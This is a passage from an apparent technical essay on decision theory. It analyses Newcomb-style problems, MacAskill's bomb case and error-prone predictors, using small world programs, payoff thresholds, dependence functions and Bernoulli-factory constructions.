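Here refusing leaves the player $100 better off than paying. The program accurately describes everything that can still happen to the player, and it omits the tails world because the player knows that tails didn't come up. If the weights express belief, it is hard to say what is wrong with omitting that world. If the weights express concern, the player may have a reason to keep counting the tails world, but only if the player cares about it, and Nesov doesn't say that the player does.

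### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill's critique contains a harsher case. The player is the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the player and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. She makes one mistake in 10²⁴ forecasts.

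Functional decision theory recommends Left. Before the prediction, a player whose policy is to take Left even on seeing a bomb can be almost certain of finding no bomb and saving $100. The chance of burning to death is 1 in 10²⁴, so taking Right is the better policy only for someone who regards that death as worse than losing $10²⁶. But the player in the story can already see the bomb, and under MacAskill's proposed principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, a person who is certain of the result of each option should choose the one with the best result. Taking Left violates this principle, which MacAskill regards as worse than any of the strange recommendations of CDT or EDT.

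Demski answered that Left is optimal given the probabilities that define the problem. A gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour and loses may regret the result, but the bet was still a good one. Demski also would not accept a decision problem that doesn't describe how agents come to be in it. Under CDT and EDT, the story about the predictor no longer matters once the player sees the bomb, and the choice is between burning and paying $100. If that were the whole problem, UDT would take Right as well. With the story included, the policy of taking Left keeps the bomb out of the box in nearly every case.

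The 2025 essay *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* stresses this reply's assumption that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure.

MacAskill, who had seen an early version of Demski's reply, didn't find expected utility under the earlier probabilities a compelling test. The critique offers a way to keep both judgements by using CDT to evaluate acts and character traits separately. It can then be right to become someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas but wrong to cooperate on a given occasion. Demski answered that separating the levels doesn't remove the conflict between them, because in many of these problems a CDT agent that could choose the procedure for its later decisions would not choose CDT.

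Dai noticed that, as with the transparent boxes, MacAskill's story doesn't say what the simulated player sees. If the simulation sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, since that is free, and the predictor leaves the bomb out. A real player who sees a bomb then knows that this is the predictor's one mistake, and the world program calls S with the input "bomb" only in that case. UDT therefore takes Right, so MacAskill's objection doesn't apply.

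If the simulation sees a bomb, S("bomb") determines both the forecast and the real choice, and UDT takes Left. Dai conceded that in this version a person who cares only about their own fate may reasonably take Right. UDT can't represent that kind of selfishness because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, in which nothing marks one run of the program as "me". Dai thought this acceptable for an AI, which nobody needs to make selfish, but more of a problem in a theory for humans. Another commenter pointed out that even a selfish person would have wanted, before opening their eyes, to commit to taking Left. Dai agreed but didn't know how to answer someone who says they never made that commitment.

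## Predictors that make mistakes

The predictor in MacAskill's bomb story makes one mistake in 10²⁴ forecasts. Slepnev's `world()` can't produce even that one, because its two calls always return the same number. Philosophers usually assume a much less accurate predictor. Neal cites three who put its accuracy at 90% and a pair of co-authors who put it at 95%. To write their versions as code, a programmer has to make a program that contains no randomness produce wrong predictions.

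### Chance as a family of programs

Dai's two examples already show how to do this. In counterfactual mugging, the two results of the coin toss became two world programs with equal weights, and in the urn problem a number fixed the order of the balls. An erring predictor can work the same way. The programmer passes the world program a number *n* from 1 to 100, gives each value a weight of one hundredth, and lets the predictor go wrong for some of the values. Here are two predictors that are right 75% of the time:

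```
def payout(guess):
    box2 = 1000000 if guess == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (1000 if agent() == 2 else 0)

def flip(n):
    if n <= 75: return payout(agent())
    return payout(3 - agent())

def toss(n):
    if n <= 50: return payout(agent())
    if n <= 75: return payout(1)
    return payout(2)
```

Both use `payout`, which fills the opaque box according to the predictor's guess and then runs the agent to get its actual choice. For any given *n*, every line is deterministic. The agent never receives *n*, so it must return the same output in all hundred programs.

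In `flip`, the predictor always runs the agent, but in 25 of the hundred programs it subtracts the agent's answer from 3, which swaps 1 and 2, and acts on the result. Neal mentions a physical version, in which the simulation is highly accurate but a careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly.

In `toss`, the predictor runs the agent in only 50 programs. In the other 50 it ignores the agent and in effect tosses a fair coin, guessing one box in 25 and both boxes in 25. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a 75% predictor of this kind.

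For accuracy R, `flip` reverses the agent's answer with probability 1 − R. `toss` runs the agent with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise guesses one box or both boxes with equal probability.

The predictors in `flip` and `toss` are equally accurate about any deterministic agent. Let *a* be the agent's output. In `flip`, the guess equals *a* unless the predictor reverses it, so it is right with probability R. In `toss`, the predictor runs the agent with probability 2R − 1, and its guess then equals *a*. Otherwise it guesses 1 or 2, each with probability 1 − R, and one of these guesses equals *a*. The guess is therefore right with probability (2R − 1) + (1 − R) = R, whether *a* is 1 or 2. Since `payout` uses only the guess and the agent's choice, the average payouts are also the same. Agents that randomise, and predictors that run them several times, need a separate analysis.

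With R = 0.75, the payouts are:

| Programs | Weight | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| `flip`, *n* from 1 to 75 | 0.75 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| `flip`, *n* from 76 to 100 | 0.25 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| `toss`, *n* from 1 to 50 | 0.50 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| `toss`, *n* from 51 to 75 | 0.25 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| `toss`, *n* from 76 to 100 | 0.25 | $0 | $1,000 |

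In both families, one-boxing averages $750,000 and two-boxing averages $251,000, the figures that Cooper and colleagues give.

But the individual programs differ. In `flip`, taking one box empties the opaque box when *n* is above 75. In `toss`, the contents don't depend on the agent when *n* is above 50, so the two-boxer's argument is correct. When R = 0.5, every program in `flip` runs the agent to make the prediction and no program in `toss` does, yet in both families the chance of a full box is one half whatever the agent returns. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent's choice matters. Only `flip` can represent a predictor that is wrong more often than right, because 2R − 1 is negative when R is below one half.

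### How accurate the predictor has to be

One-boxing pays a million whenever the predictor is right, so it averages 1,000,000R. Two-boxing pays a million whenever the predictor is wrong, plus a certain $1,000, so it averages 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000. One-boxing is ahead when

1,000,000R > 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000, that is, when R > 0.5005.

Neal derives the same threshold for EDT. More generally, if the transparent box holds K and the opaque box may hold M, the threshold is ½ + K/(2M). Some authors make the opaque box worth only ten times as much as the transparent one, so R must exceed 0.55.

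These thresholds are lower than many people expect. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. At that accuracy, one-boxing averages $600,000 in these programs and two-boxing $401,000. Neal recommends two-boxing against a predictor that relies on statistics, but thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people would take one box. One-boxing's lead also changes little just below R = 1, falling from $999,000 with a perfect predictor to $979,000 with one that is right 99% of the time.

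In counterfactual mugging with Dai's amounts, the predictor's errors matter only on tails. An agent that pays when asked has $0 on heads and averages $100 + $10,000R on tails. An agent that refuses has $100 on heads and averages $100 + $10,000(1 − R) on tails. With a fair coin, paying averages $50 + $5,000R and refusing averages $5,100 − $5,000R, so paying is better when R > 0.505. The general formula gives the same result if K is the $100 that Omega asks for and M is the $10,000 prize. This result holds only for an agent that still counts the tails world after seeing heads.

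*Towards a New Decision Theory* doesn't say how much paying must raise the probability of the favourable forecast. If the predictor has accuracy R, paying raises it from 1 − R to R, a margin of 2R − 1. A margin of one percentage point is enough with Dai's amounts, and a tenth of a point in Newcomb's problem.

Twins need to be much more alike. The payoffs used earlier are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. If the other player makes the same move with probability R, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3R, and defecting has an expected payoff of 2R + 5(1 − R) = 5 − 3R. Cooperating is better only when R is above 5/6, or about 83%.

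Cooper and colleagues describe a case just above that threshold. A prisoner named Dorothea thinks her twin is as likely to cooperate as Dorothea herself would be after taking a medicine. The medicine has a 20% chance of confusing her so that she chooses at random, and otherwise leaves her reasoning intact. This is `toss` with R = 0.9. Her twin cooperates with probability 0.9 if Dorothea is sure to cooperate, and with probability 0.1 if she is sure to defect. Her expected payoff is 2.7 if she cooperates and 2.3 if she defects.

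### Different error rates for one-boxers and two-boxers

A predictor may be better at recognizing one kind of player than the other. Let R₁ be the probability that it guesses correctly if the agent takes one box, and R₂ the probability that it guesses correctly if the agent takes both. One-boxing averages 1,000,000R₁ and two-boxing averages 1,000,000(1 − R₂) + 1,000. One-boxing has the higher average payoff when R₁ + R₂ > 1.001, or equivalently when the average of the two rates exceeds 0.5005. According to Neal, David Lewis in 1979 stated the condition for the prisoner's dilemma in terms of this average.

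Only the weights in `toss` have to change. The predictor runs the agent with probability R₁ + R₂ − 1, guesses one box regardless with probability 1 − R₂, and guesses both boxes regardless with probability 1 − R₁. These probabilities add up to 1. If the agent takes one box, the guess is right with probability (R₁ + R₂ − 1) + (1 − R₂) = R₁. If it takes both, the guess is right with probability (R₁ + R₂ − 1) + (1 − R₁) = R₂.

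Neal considers a predictor with R₁ = 0.2 and R₂ = 0.9 and wonders whether even followers of EDT would take one box. A one-boxer has an 80% chance of getting nothing, but averages $200,000, against $101,000 for a two-boxer. As a version of `toss`, this predictor leaves the box empty whatever the agent does in 80% of the weighted programs, fills it whatever the agent does in 10%, and runs the agent in the remaining 10%. Those last programs are enough to make one-boxing better on average, because the agent's choice there determines whether it gets $1,000,000, while in the others it affects only $1,000.

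A 1992 experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky, which Neal describes, also had unequal rates. The first box always held 20 points. They told 40 people that a program had already predicted whether they would take only the second box or both. Supposedly, 92% of those who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17% of those who took both. If those figures had described each participant's chances, one-boxing would have averaged 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. The program did not exist. Of the participants, 65% took only the second box.

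Levi's predictor, which forecasts two-boxing for everyone, has R₁ = 0 and R₂ = 1. It runs the agent with probability zero, so two-boxing is better no matter how often the predictor is right overall. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose first reaction to Newcomb's problem was that a 90% accurate predictor is no mystery, since it could forecast two-boxing for everyone. Stalnaker had assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes, and later learned that many people don't.

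### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose all we know is that a predictor was right about 90 of its last 100 players. It may have run the code of 90 players correctly and acted on the opposite answer for the other ten. Each of the 90 then faces `payout(agent())` and should take one box. Each of the ten faces `payout(3 - agent())` and can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. No player faces `flip` with R = 0.9, although most people would write that program after hearing "90% accurate".

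`flip` is still the right program for an agent that has no information about which group it is in, because such an agent gives one program a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and that mixture is `flip`. One-boxing then averages $900,000. If the agent instead receives its group as an input, it can take one box in the larger group and both in the smaller, which averages $1,000,100.

Watching one agent play many times doesn't show which program is running. Suppose a deterministic agent takes both boxes a thousand times and finds the opaque box empty every time. Both `payout(agent())` and `payout(2)` produce that record, but one-boxing is better under the first and two-boxing is better under the second. The record shows that R₂ is high, but it contains no evidence about R₁, because this agent never takes one box. Other players' records can show what happens when those players take one box, but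 not what would happen if this agent did.

Neal therefore distinguishes two probabilities. An outside observer measures the predictor's accuracy as the fraction of past one-boxers and the fraction of past two-boxers it got right. A participant has to judge how likely the predictor is to be right about *them*, given everything they know about themselves, including how their deliberation has gone so far. On Neal's definition, a situation is a proper Newcomb problem only if these two probabilities agree, at least closely. They agree if the participant knows nothing that sets them apart from other participants.

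A predictor's overall success rate can differ from the accuracy a participant should expect in their own case when the participant knows something the predictor doesn't. In one of Neal's calculations, a predictor is right about 70% of people, whichever choice they make. Participants also know whether they have some trait that the predictor ignores, such as having read Nozick's paper, and they start with no opinion about how either group tends to choose. If 80% of people are in one group and 20% in the other, someone in the larger group should put the predictor's accuracy at about 73.5%, and someone in the smaller group at only 56.2%. The overall success rate comes mostly from the larger group, so it is weaker evidence about the smaller one. By the formula above, one-boxing is ahead by $399,000 at 70% accuracy but by only $123,000 at 56.2%.

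A predictor can be accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers even when no individual's choice affects its prediction. In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40% of people take one box, and nobody outside the category does. The predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone outside the category. For each person inside, it randomly forecasts one-boxing with a probability of 94%. It then predicts correctly for 94% of all one-boxers and 94% of all two-boxers.

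But a member of the category who takes both boxes finds the million 94% of the time. That person's world program is `payout(1)` with weight 0.94 and `payout(2)` with weight 0.06, and taking both boxes is $1,000 better in either case. This assumes that membership doesn't depend on the agent's code. Whether it does is a separate question about predictors that use statistical traits.

A predictor that is right about 99.99% of people can be wrong every time about at most one person in 10,000. Neal notes that this makes it harder for a participant to believe they are a special case. But the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine who the exceptions are, so a participant who has just thought of what seems a clever and unusual argument for two-boxing may still suspect that the predictor didn't foresee it.

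### Running an outdated copy

In `flip` and `toss`, the errors come from chance. A predictor can also err because it runs a worse copy of the agent, such as last year's version or one that stops reasoning sooner:

```
def outdated():
    return payout(old_agent())
```

This program has no *n*. If `old_agent()` is deterministic, the predictor is either right or wrong about this agent, and the code contains no R at all. The only uncertainty is the agent's own, if it hasn't worked out what `old_agent()` returns. (An agent with enough computing power could simply run the old copy, which creates problems of its own.)

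The earlier arithmetic still applies. Let r₁ be the probability that the old copy returns 1 if the agent returns 1, and r₂ the probability that it returns 2 if the agent returns 2. One-boxing is better when r₁ + r₂ > 1.001. In `toss`, the programmer chose the weights that fix these probabilities, but here the agent has to estimate them by reasoning about two pieces of code.

`Omega_Predict`, whose code Dai left out, gives the agent's unspecified "mathematical intuition" the same task. Calling the predictor "90% accurate" would make the missing details less obvious without supplying them.

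To justify taking one box, the agent needs a reason to think that the old copy's output varies with its own. Suppose it is only 95% sure that `old_agent()` returns 1, whatever the agent itself returns. The prediction is then right with probability 0.95 if the agent takes one box, but r₂, the probability that it is right if the agent takes both, is only 0.05. The two rates add up to exactly 1, so the agent should take both boxes.

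Whether there is such a reason depends on what changed between the versions. If an update altered only how the agent plays chess, both versions presumably work through Newcomb's problem by the same steps, and the dependence is nearly complete. If the update changed how the agent compares outcomes, the old copy's answer may have little to do with the new version's. Most updates would fall between these cases, and a list of changed lines doesn't directly give values for r₁ and r₂. Dai's example of a program S' that matches S on some inputs is easier, because the agent knows which inputs those are.

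Past agreement between the versions is as unreliable a guide as a success rate over a population. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* describes gradually raising the amount in the transparent box from one cent to $100 million. At some point almost anyone would switch from one-boxing to two-boxing, and close to that point even a near-perfect predictor might fail. Suppose the agent switches at $100,000 and its simplified copy at $90,000. They disagree only between those two amounts, so the copy would get an excellent score in a test that ran from one cent to $100 million. But with $95,000 in the transparent box, the copy takes both boxes and the agent takes only the opaque one, so the prediction is wrong every time and the agent gets nothing.

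Estimating r₂ is even harder for an agent that knows it will return 1, because it again has to reason from a false mathematical statement about its own output. The code of `flip` and `toss` shows what the predictor would do for either output, but in `outdated()` the agent has to decide how much of `old_agent()` to imagine changing along with itself.

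## Which imperfect predictors can be built from calls to the agent

The predictors in `flip` and `toss` use chance, but the agent they face does not. Suppose the agent may also toss coins, so that it can take one box with probability 0.9, for example. Whoever writes the world program then has to decide where each call gets its random bits:

```
def world(r1, r2):
    box2 = 1000000 if agent(r1) == 1 else 0
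    return box2 + (1000 if agent(r2) == 2 else 0)
```

Here `r1` and `r2` are strings of random bits, and `agent` is a deterministic function of the string it receives. As in `flip(n)`, a weighted family of programs represents chance, with one program for each pair of strings. If only pairs with `r1` equal to `r2` have weight, the two calls share their randomness and the predictor is always right. If all pairs have equal weight, the two calls use independent random bits. For an agent that one-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor is then right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5.

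In Newcomb's problem, whether the calls share random bits makes no difference to the average payout. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the average is 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) either way, because `world` adds two amounts that each depend on a single call. But Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which it matters. The agent may pay $1 to take box 1 or box 2, or it may take nothing. Beforehand, a predictor runs the agent and puts $3 in the box that this run did not take, or in a random box if the run took neither. With fresh bits, the agent should toss a coin to choose a box. It finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. With shared bits, any box it takes is empty, so it should take nothing.

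Both arrangements could describe a human player. In one of Neal's examples, a player takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The player doesn't know the sum in advance, so the choice seems random to them, but an accurate simulation of the player would add the same digits and make the same choice. A player who tosses a real coin draws fresh bits, unless the predictor also simulates the coin accurately. From here on, each call draws fresh bits unless stated otherwise.

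### Why one call is enough for a deterministic agent

An imperfect predictor fills the opaque box with probability *x* if the agent takes one box and probability *y* if the agent takes both. A program can run the agent once and then toss a biased coin, filling the box with probability *x* after output 1 and *y* after output 2. This reproduces any pair of error rates, including those of a predictor that is usually wrong.

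If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, this program fills the box with probability *xp* + *y*(1 − *p*), which rises or falls in a straight line from *y* at *p* = 0 to *x* at *p* = 1. A deterministic agent always has *p* = 0 or *p* = 1, so any curve with the same endpoints would give it the same payouts. For an agent that randomises, the values in between matter too, and a predictor needn't follow a straight line. For example, it might predict well when *p* is near 0 or 1 and poorly otherwise.

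### Dependence functions

Cooper and colleagues use the term *dependence function* for a curve F such that, if the agent cooperates with probability *p*, its twin cooperates with probability F(*p*). For an exact copy that draws independent random bits, F(*p*) = *p*. If there are more than two actions, F takes the agent's list of probabilities and returns the twin's. The function does not specify why the two are related, and the reason could be a simulation, a brain scan or a shared upbringing.

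Suppose a program runs the agent N times and then chooses an action, perhaps with some randomness of its own. Cooper and colleagues prove that such a program can produce F if and only if F(*p*) and the probability of the other action, 1 − F(*p*), can both be written as polynomials in *p* and 1 − *p* with no negative coefficients and degree at most N. For example, F(*p*) = 1 − *p* meets this condition.

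One half of the proof starts from the program. A particular sequence of N outputs, *k* of which are C (cooperate), has probability *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. After each sequence, the program cooperates with some probability between 0 and 1. Multiplying these two probabilities and summing over all sequences gives a polynomial in *p* and 1 − *p* of degree at most N, with no negative coefficients.

The other half starts from the polynomial F(*p*). In both F(*p*) and 1 − F(*p*), any term of lower degree can be multiplied by *p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1, until every term has degree N. The two polynomials add up to 1, which is also (*p* + (1 − *p*))ᴺ, so their coefficients for *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ add up to the number of sequences of length N with *k* C's. Dividing F's coefficient by that number gives a probability, and the program can cooperate with that probability whenever *k* runs return C.

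For example, a program produces 3*p*(1 − *p*) if it runs the agent three times and cooperates unless all three outputs are the same. The number of runs needed can be much larger than the degree of the original formula. The function 3.9*p*(1 − *p*) needs 39 runs, and 3.99*p*(1 − *p*) needs 399.

No number of runs is enough for 4*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is ½, this function equals 1, so the program must cooperate whatever the runs return. When *p* is 0, the function equals 0 and every run returns D (defect), so the program must not cooperate after N D's. These requirements conflict because an agent with *p* = ½ also produces N D's in a row with probability 1 in 2ᴺ. With two actions, this is the only obstacle, so a polynomial works if it is constant or if it never reaches 0 or 1 strictly between *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. With three or more actions, there are other obstacles.

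### A twin who takes a majority vote

The main example in Cooper and colleagues is another prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her identical twin, Theodora, with the same payoffs as before. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming new memories, and she faces the choice on two separate awakenings. Her decisions count as cooperation only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that Theodora reasons as she does but is more indecisive, so that on each awakening Theodora cooperates with probability

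F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

The last coefficient is negative, but the same function is also

F(*p*) = (1/6)(1 − *p*)³ + (1/2)*p*(1 − *p*)² + (5/2)*p*²(1 − *p*) + (5/6)*p*³.

There are 1, 3, 3 and 1 sequences with zero, one, two and three C's, respectively. Dividing the coefficients by these counts gives 1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 5/6. So on each awakening, Theodora can run Dorothea three times, then with probability 5/6 do what the majority of the runs did, and otherwise do the opposite. The world program calls Dorothea seven times in total, three times on each of the two awakenings and once for Dorothea's own decision.

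Defecting adds 2 to Dorothea's payoff whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation adds 3, so Dorothea's expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*) + 3F(*p*)². This is the same, about 2.08, whether she always cooperates or always defects. Her expected payoff is highest, about 2.19, when she cooperates with probability 0.88. Defecting occasionally reduces Theodora's cooperation only slightly, because when one of the simulated Dorotheas defects, the other two usually outvote it. Randomising can also leave her worse off, with the lowest expected payoff, about 1.68, at *p* ≈ 0.36.

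These models were built to find beliefs about being inside a simulation under which CDT would recommend the ex ante optimal policy, which here is to cooperate with probability 0.88.

### When no fixed number of runs is enough

In a second version of the story, Theodora cooperates on both awakenings with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. She draws fresh bits each time, so on each awakening she cooperates with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1). This isn't a polynomial in *p*, so no fixed number of runs can produce it. If the two awakenings shared their random bits, one run would be enough.

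A program can still produce the square root if it can vary the number of runs. Probability theorists call this the *Bernoulli factory* problem, which *Multiparameter Bernoulli Factories* (Paes Leme and Schneider, 2022) describes as manufacturing new coins from old. Given a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability *p*, the task is to produce an event with probability f(*p*) by tossing the coin as often as necessary. For f(*p*) = *p*² − *p*³, three tosses are enough, because this is the probability of two heads followed by a tail.

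For Theodora's square root, there is a recipe based on the series

1 − √(1 − *x*) = *x*/2 + *x*²/8 + *x*³/16 + 5*x*⁴/128 + …

The coefficients are all positive and add up to 1, so the program can use them as probabilities. It chooses a number *n*, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/8, 3 with probability 1/16, and so on. It then runs Dorothea up to *n* times, replacing each output with a fair coin toss one time in five, so each run defects with probability *x* = 0.9 − 0.8*p*. Theodora defects only if all *n* runs defect. By the series, this happens with probability 1 − √(0.8*p* + 0.1), as required. The program can stop at the first C, so it needs at most ten runs on average.

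This is one case of a general result. According to *Nearly optimal Bernoulli factories for linear functions* (2013), a method for doubling a coin's probability of heads can be used to make a coin whose probability of heads is any real-analytic function of the original probability, provided the function stays below 1 by a fixed margin. (A function is real-analytic if a power series gives its values near every point.) *New coins from old, smoothly* (2008) gives a condition that covers functions more generally. It uses a lower and an upper polynomial for each number of tosses, and the gap between them must shrink to zero as the number of tosses grows. The gap is the probability that the procedure still needs another toss.

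Some continuous functions of *p* still can't be built this way. One is "double *p*, but stop at 1", which *Simulating Events of Unknown Probabilities via Reverse Time Martingales* (2009) proves impossible. When *p* is ½, the program has to act after every sequence of outputs that could end the procedure. The same sequences can occur when *p* is ¼, so the program would act whenever it finishes, though it should act only half the time. The same argument rules out 4*p*(1 − *p*), even with a variable number of runs.

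### Approximating the other functions

A program can approximate any continuous dependence function F as closely as its writer likes. In Cooper and colleagues' method, the program runs the agent N times, finds the fraction of runs that returned C, and applies F to that fraction. If three of four runs return C, the program cooperates with probability F(0.75). If F(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of returning C, the program's overall probability of cooperating is 4*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 1/N), so 100 runs bring it within 0.01 of the right probability for every *p*. As N grows, the ex ante optimal policies against the approximation also approach those against the original function.

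Another method uses a few runs to match F only near the policy that the agent expects to follow. Suppose Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain in the square-root version. At *p* = 1, F has a value of 0.949 and a slope of 0.422. A program can match both with a single run by cooperating with probability 0.949 after C and 0.527 after D, which gives a straight line tangent to F at *p* = 1. A model of this kind exists at a given policy exactly when F is differentiable there. Matching a steep curve takes more runs. For example, a program with a fixed number of runs needs at least seven to match a slope of 2 at *p* = ½.

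Matching the slope is enough for judging small changes of policy, which is all that CDT needs in this framework. But a world program that only matches the slope is not right for every policy. If Dorothea always defected, the one-run program would have Theodora cooperate with probability 0.527 instead of the correct 0.316, so the writer needs a different program to evaluate that policy.

Neither method works where a function jumps. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. The dependence function is 0 at *p* = 0 and 1 everywhere else, so the agent should never drink.

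Suppose this demon is replaced with one that runs the agent 1,000 times and poisons the wine if the agent drinks in any run. An agent that drinks with probability one in a million will probably get through all 1,000 runs without drinking. It comes out slightly ahead on average, as does any agent whose probability of drinking is above zero but below about one in 100,000. More runs shrink this range but never remove it. For any fixed number of runs, the probability of poisoning is a continuous function of the agent's probability of drinking, so it cannot reproduce the original demon's jump at zero.

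### Outvoting oneself in Newcomb's problem

Neal considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs three simulations of the player and goes by the majority. The player and all three simulations take one box with probability *p*, each tossing its own coin. The predictor fills the opaque box if two or three simulations take one box, which has probability

*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

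The player's average payout is 1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *p*). The slope of *q* is 6*p*(1 − *p*), so the payout is highest where

6,000,000*p*(1 − *p*) = 1,000.

The solution near 1 is *p* ≈ 0.999833, so the player should take both boxes about one time in 6,000. The average payout is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than the player would get by always taking one box.

Randomising can raise the player's expected payoff because one two-boxing simulation can't change the majority. If the player and each of the three simulations take both boxes with a small probability *e*, the player gains an average of 1,000*e* from the transparent box. The opaque box is empty only when at least two simulations take both boxes, so the expected loss is roughly 3,000,000*e*², which is smaller than the gain when *e* is small enough. With only one simulation, the expected loss would be 1,000,000*e*, which is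 always larger than the gain.

Eight cents is very little, but the gain is larger if the opaque box holds less money or the predictor runs more simulations. If the box holds $10,000 instead of $1 million, the best policy gains $8.43. With the original $1 million and five simulations, it gains $3.87. As the number of simulations grows, the best *p* falls towards ½ and the gain approaches $500. Adding simulations makes the predictor better at detecting which choice the player favours, but also makes it easier for the player to sometimes take both boxes without emptying the opaque one.

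Neal thinks the example refutes the idea that a player and their simulations are one person who must make the same choice each time. They have the same policy, but it includes a coin toss, which can land differently for each of them. If they all used the same random bits, the three simulations would do whatever the player does. The vote would then give the same result as a single run, and always taking one box would be best.

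### Reading the probabilities or punishing their use

A predictor with access to the agent's source code might be able to compute *p* directly instead of sampling the agent's actions. Neal mentions computer scientist Scott Aaronson's suggestion that the predictor fill the opaque box with probability *p*. EDT then recommends *p* = 1 and CDT recommends *p* = 0, so they disagree as in the original problem. A predictor that ran the agent once with fresh bits would have the same dependence function, F(*p*) = *p*, so the player's average payout would also be the same.

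The two kinds of predictor differ when the function has a jump. Suppose the predictor reads *p* and fills the box whenever *p* is at least ½. A player who tosses a fair coin always finds the box full and averages $1,000,500. In one of Neal's examples, half the players take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart fills the box for the first group only, and correctly predicts 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can work out, before choosing at random, that the box is full.

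Nozick prevented this by specifying that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the player randomises. The dependence function is then 1 at *p* = 1 and 0 everywhere else. Neal finds the restriction unmotivated and compares it to withholding the million from anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms.

A predictor that only samples the agent's choices can't reproduce Nozick's rule exactly, but it can discourage randomising. Suppose it fills the box only when the agent takes one box in all N runs. If the agent takes one box with probability *p* in each run, the box is full with probability *p*ᴺ, and always taking one box is the best policy for any N. With 1,000 runs, an agent that takes one box with probability 0.999 finds the box empty about 63% of the time.

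Penalties for inconsistency don't always stop an agent from randomising. Cooper and colleagues change the $3 game so that the predictor runs the agent four times and leaves both boxes empty unless all four runs make the same choice. Choosing a box by coin toss now loses about 81 cents on average. The best policy is to take nothing about 95% of the time and a box otherwise, which gains about a cent on average. Usually all four runs take nothing, so the predictor puts the $3 in a random box, and the agent occasionally pays $1 for a 50% chance of getting it.

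A predictor can also find the agent's exact probabilities if it chooses the agent's random bits itself. An agent that uses ten bits can receive 1,024 different strings. The predictor can call the agent on each string, count the outputs, and apply any rule to *p*, including Nozick's rule or the demon's. The polynomial condition doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to predictors that receive random samples. But each extra bit doubles the number of calls, and an agent that uses 100 bits would require about 10³⁰.

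## Predictors with less computing power than the agent

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute far more than the predictor. Slepnev wrote it up in *Example decision theory problem* (2011), and people now call it *agent simulates predictor*. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but it knows which decision theory the agent follows and roughly how much the agent can compute. The agent follows UDT and can run the predictor's whole program.

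The agent works out the forecast before it chooses. It then knows what the opaque box holds, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can't follow the agent's calculation in detail, but it can tell that the agent will finish it and take both boxes whatever the result. So the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to work out the forecast could have got $1 million. Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with earlier prisoner's dilemmas that had a similar problem.

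### A short search and a long one

Slepnev turned the story into two proof searches. The world program looks much like `world2()`:

```
def world():
    box2 = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (1000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

`agent()` searches every proof up to length M and returns the action with the highest payoff it has proved. `predictor()` searches every proof up to a much smaller length N for one that shows what `agent()` returns, then acts on that result. The predictor also has an axiom that the agent lacks, which is that the agent's axioms are consistent.

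M has to be enormous. There are about 2ᴺ strings of N bits, so a proof that retraces the predictor's search one string at a time needs at least that many steps. If M is large enough, the predictor can reason as follows, where X is the unknown amount in the opaque box:

1. The agent can retrace the whole of `predictor()`, so it proves what X is.
2. It therefore proves that returning 1 implies a payoff of X and that returning 2 implies X + 1,000.
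3. Suppose it returns 1 all the same. Then it must also have proved that returning 1 implies at least X + 1,000.
4. `world()` can't return two different amounts, so the agent's axioms would be inconsistent.
5. The extra axiom rules this out, so the agent returns 2.

The argument is short even if M is huge, because a number like 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few symbols to write. If the argument fits within N, the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty, so X is 0.

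The agent has then proved that one-boxing implies $0 and two-boxing implies $1,000. It has no proof that one-boxing implies $1,000,000, because an agent of this kind with sound axioms never proves two different payoffs for the same action. It also cannot prove beforehand that it will take both boxes. The predictor can prove this only with the extra axiom.

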